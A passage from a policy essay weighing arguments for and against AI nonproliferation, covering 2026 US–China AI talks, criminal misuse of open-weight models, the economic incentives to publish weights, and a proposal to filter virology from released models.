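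Kapoor and Narayanan, who are critics of nonproliferation, also say that real enforcement would require restrictions on open-weight models, and even on access to capable closed ones. They fear that governments would end up with permanent powers over what people may build and publish, and they ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case is a fair warning about overreach, but it doesn't settle what to do about models that write exploits, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it.

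AI Frontiers also objects that even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value depends on how advanced it is. This is a good point about competition between states, where having a model a year behind is a handicap. It is less convincing about misuse, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the target. In cybersecurity, an old model becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not become less dangerous in this way.

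Some critics reject nonproliferation altogether. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on security instead. Kapoor and Narayanan are more moderate. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time, but they object to relying on a single chokepoint, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could make it fail. They would rather put the effort into testing the systems of schools and hospitals, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

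In cybersecurity, events in 2026 mostly support Kapoor and Narayanan, since restricting Mythos Preview gained only a few months. The case for nonproliferation is stronger in biology, where defenses take much longer to build. But as Kapoor and Narayanan note, an attacker with the knowledge still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control some of those without restricting AI.

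### What the United States and China have agreed

If publishing weights is the weak point, the American and Chinese governments matter most, because almost all developers near the frontier are in their countries. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On November 10 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

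Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said America's best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead. At the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

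None of these agreements limits what a developer may train or publish. The incident channel could still prevent a different kind of disaster. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. For that to work, the two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

### Keeping tools from criminals and terrorists

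In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan argues that the United States and China are both vulnerable to criminals and terrorists with powerful AI. He proposes common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't switch to models from whichever country has weaker safeguards, and wants governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, thinks cooperation is easier if it aims to keep the most dangerous tools from such groups rather than to hold back either country's development.

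Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike's account is firmer evidence of harm from an open-weight model than the Black October disclosures, though it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

But countries that all want to stop criminals may still publish models that criminals can use. Suppose that publishing a model earns China $3 billion in business and influence, while criminals who use it cost China $1 billion and other countries $5 billion. China would gain $2 billion overall, and the world as a whole would lose $3 billion. China would therefore have a reason to publish unless other countries offered something in return for not publishing. The United States could offer matching limits on its own open-weight models, but the August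 framework exempts those models.

An agreement on publishing models would be easier to verify than an agreement on training them, because a government can hide a training run but not a model that anyone can download. Each side could check whether the other's companies were complying by testing the published weights for the forbidden abilities. Either side could still cheat by staging a leak, since a stolen model would be hard to tell from one released on purpose.

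A deal between two countries would only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, because developers elsewhere would eventually catch up. Zheng wants it to grow into a wider agreement through the United Nations. Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese scholars, warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries. Governments that expect to lose access to useful AI would have little reason to join, so the rules would have to be narrow.

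Biology looks like the best place for Washington and Beijing to start. Both governments employ hackers and may want to keep some software flaws unpatched for their own use, but neither gains anything if a terrorist releases a virus. They could require developers to filter virology out of open-weight models. Chan told The Straits Times that a grand bargain on AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, but a rule this narrow would not need one. Both governments would still have to make it binding on every developer in their countries.
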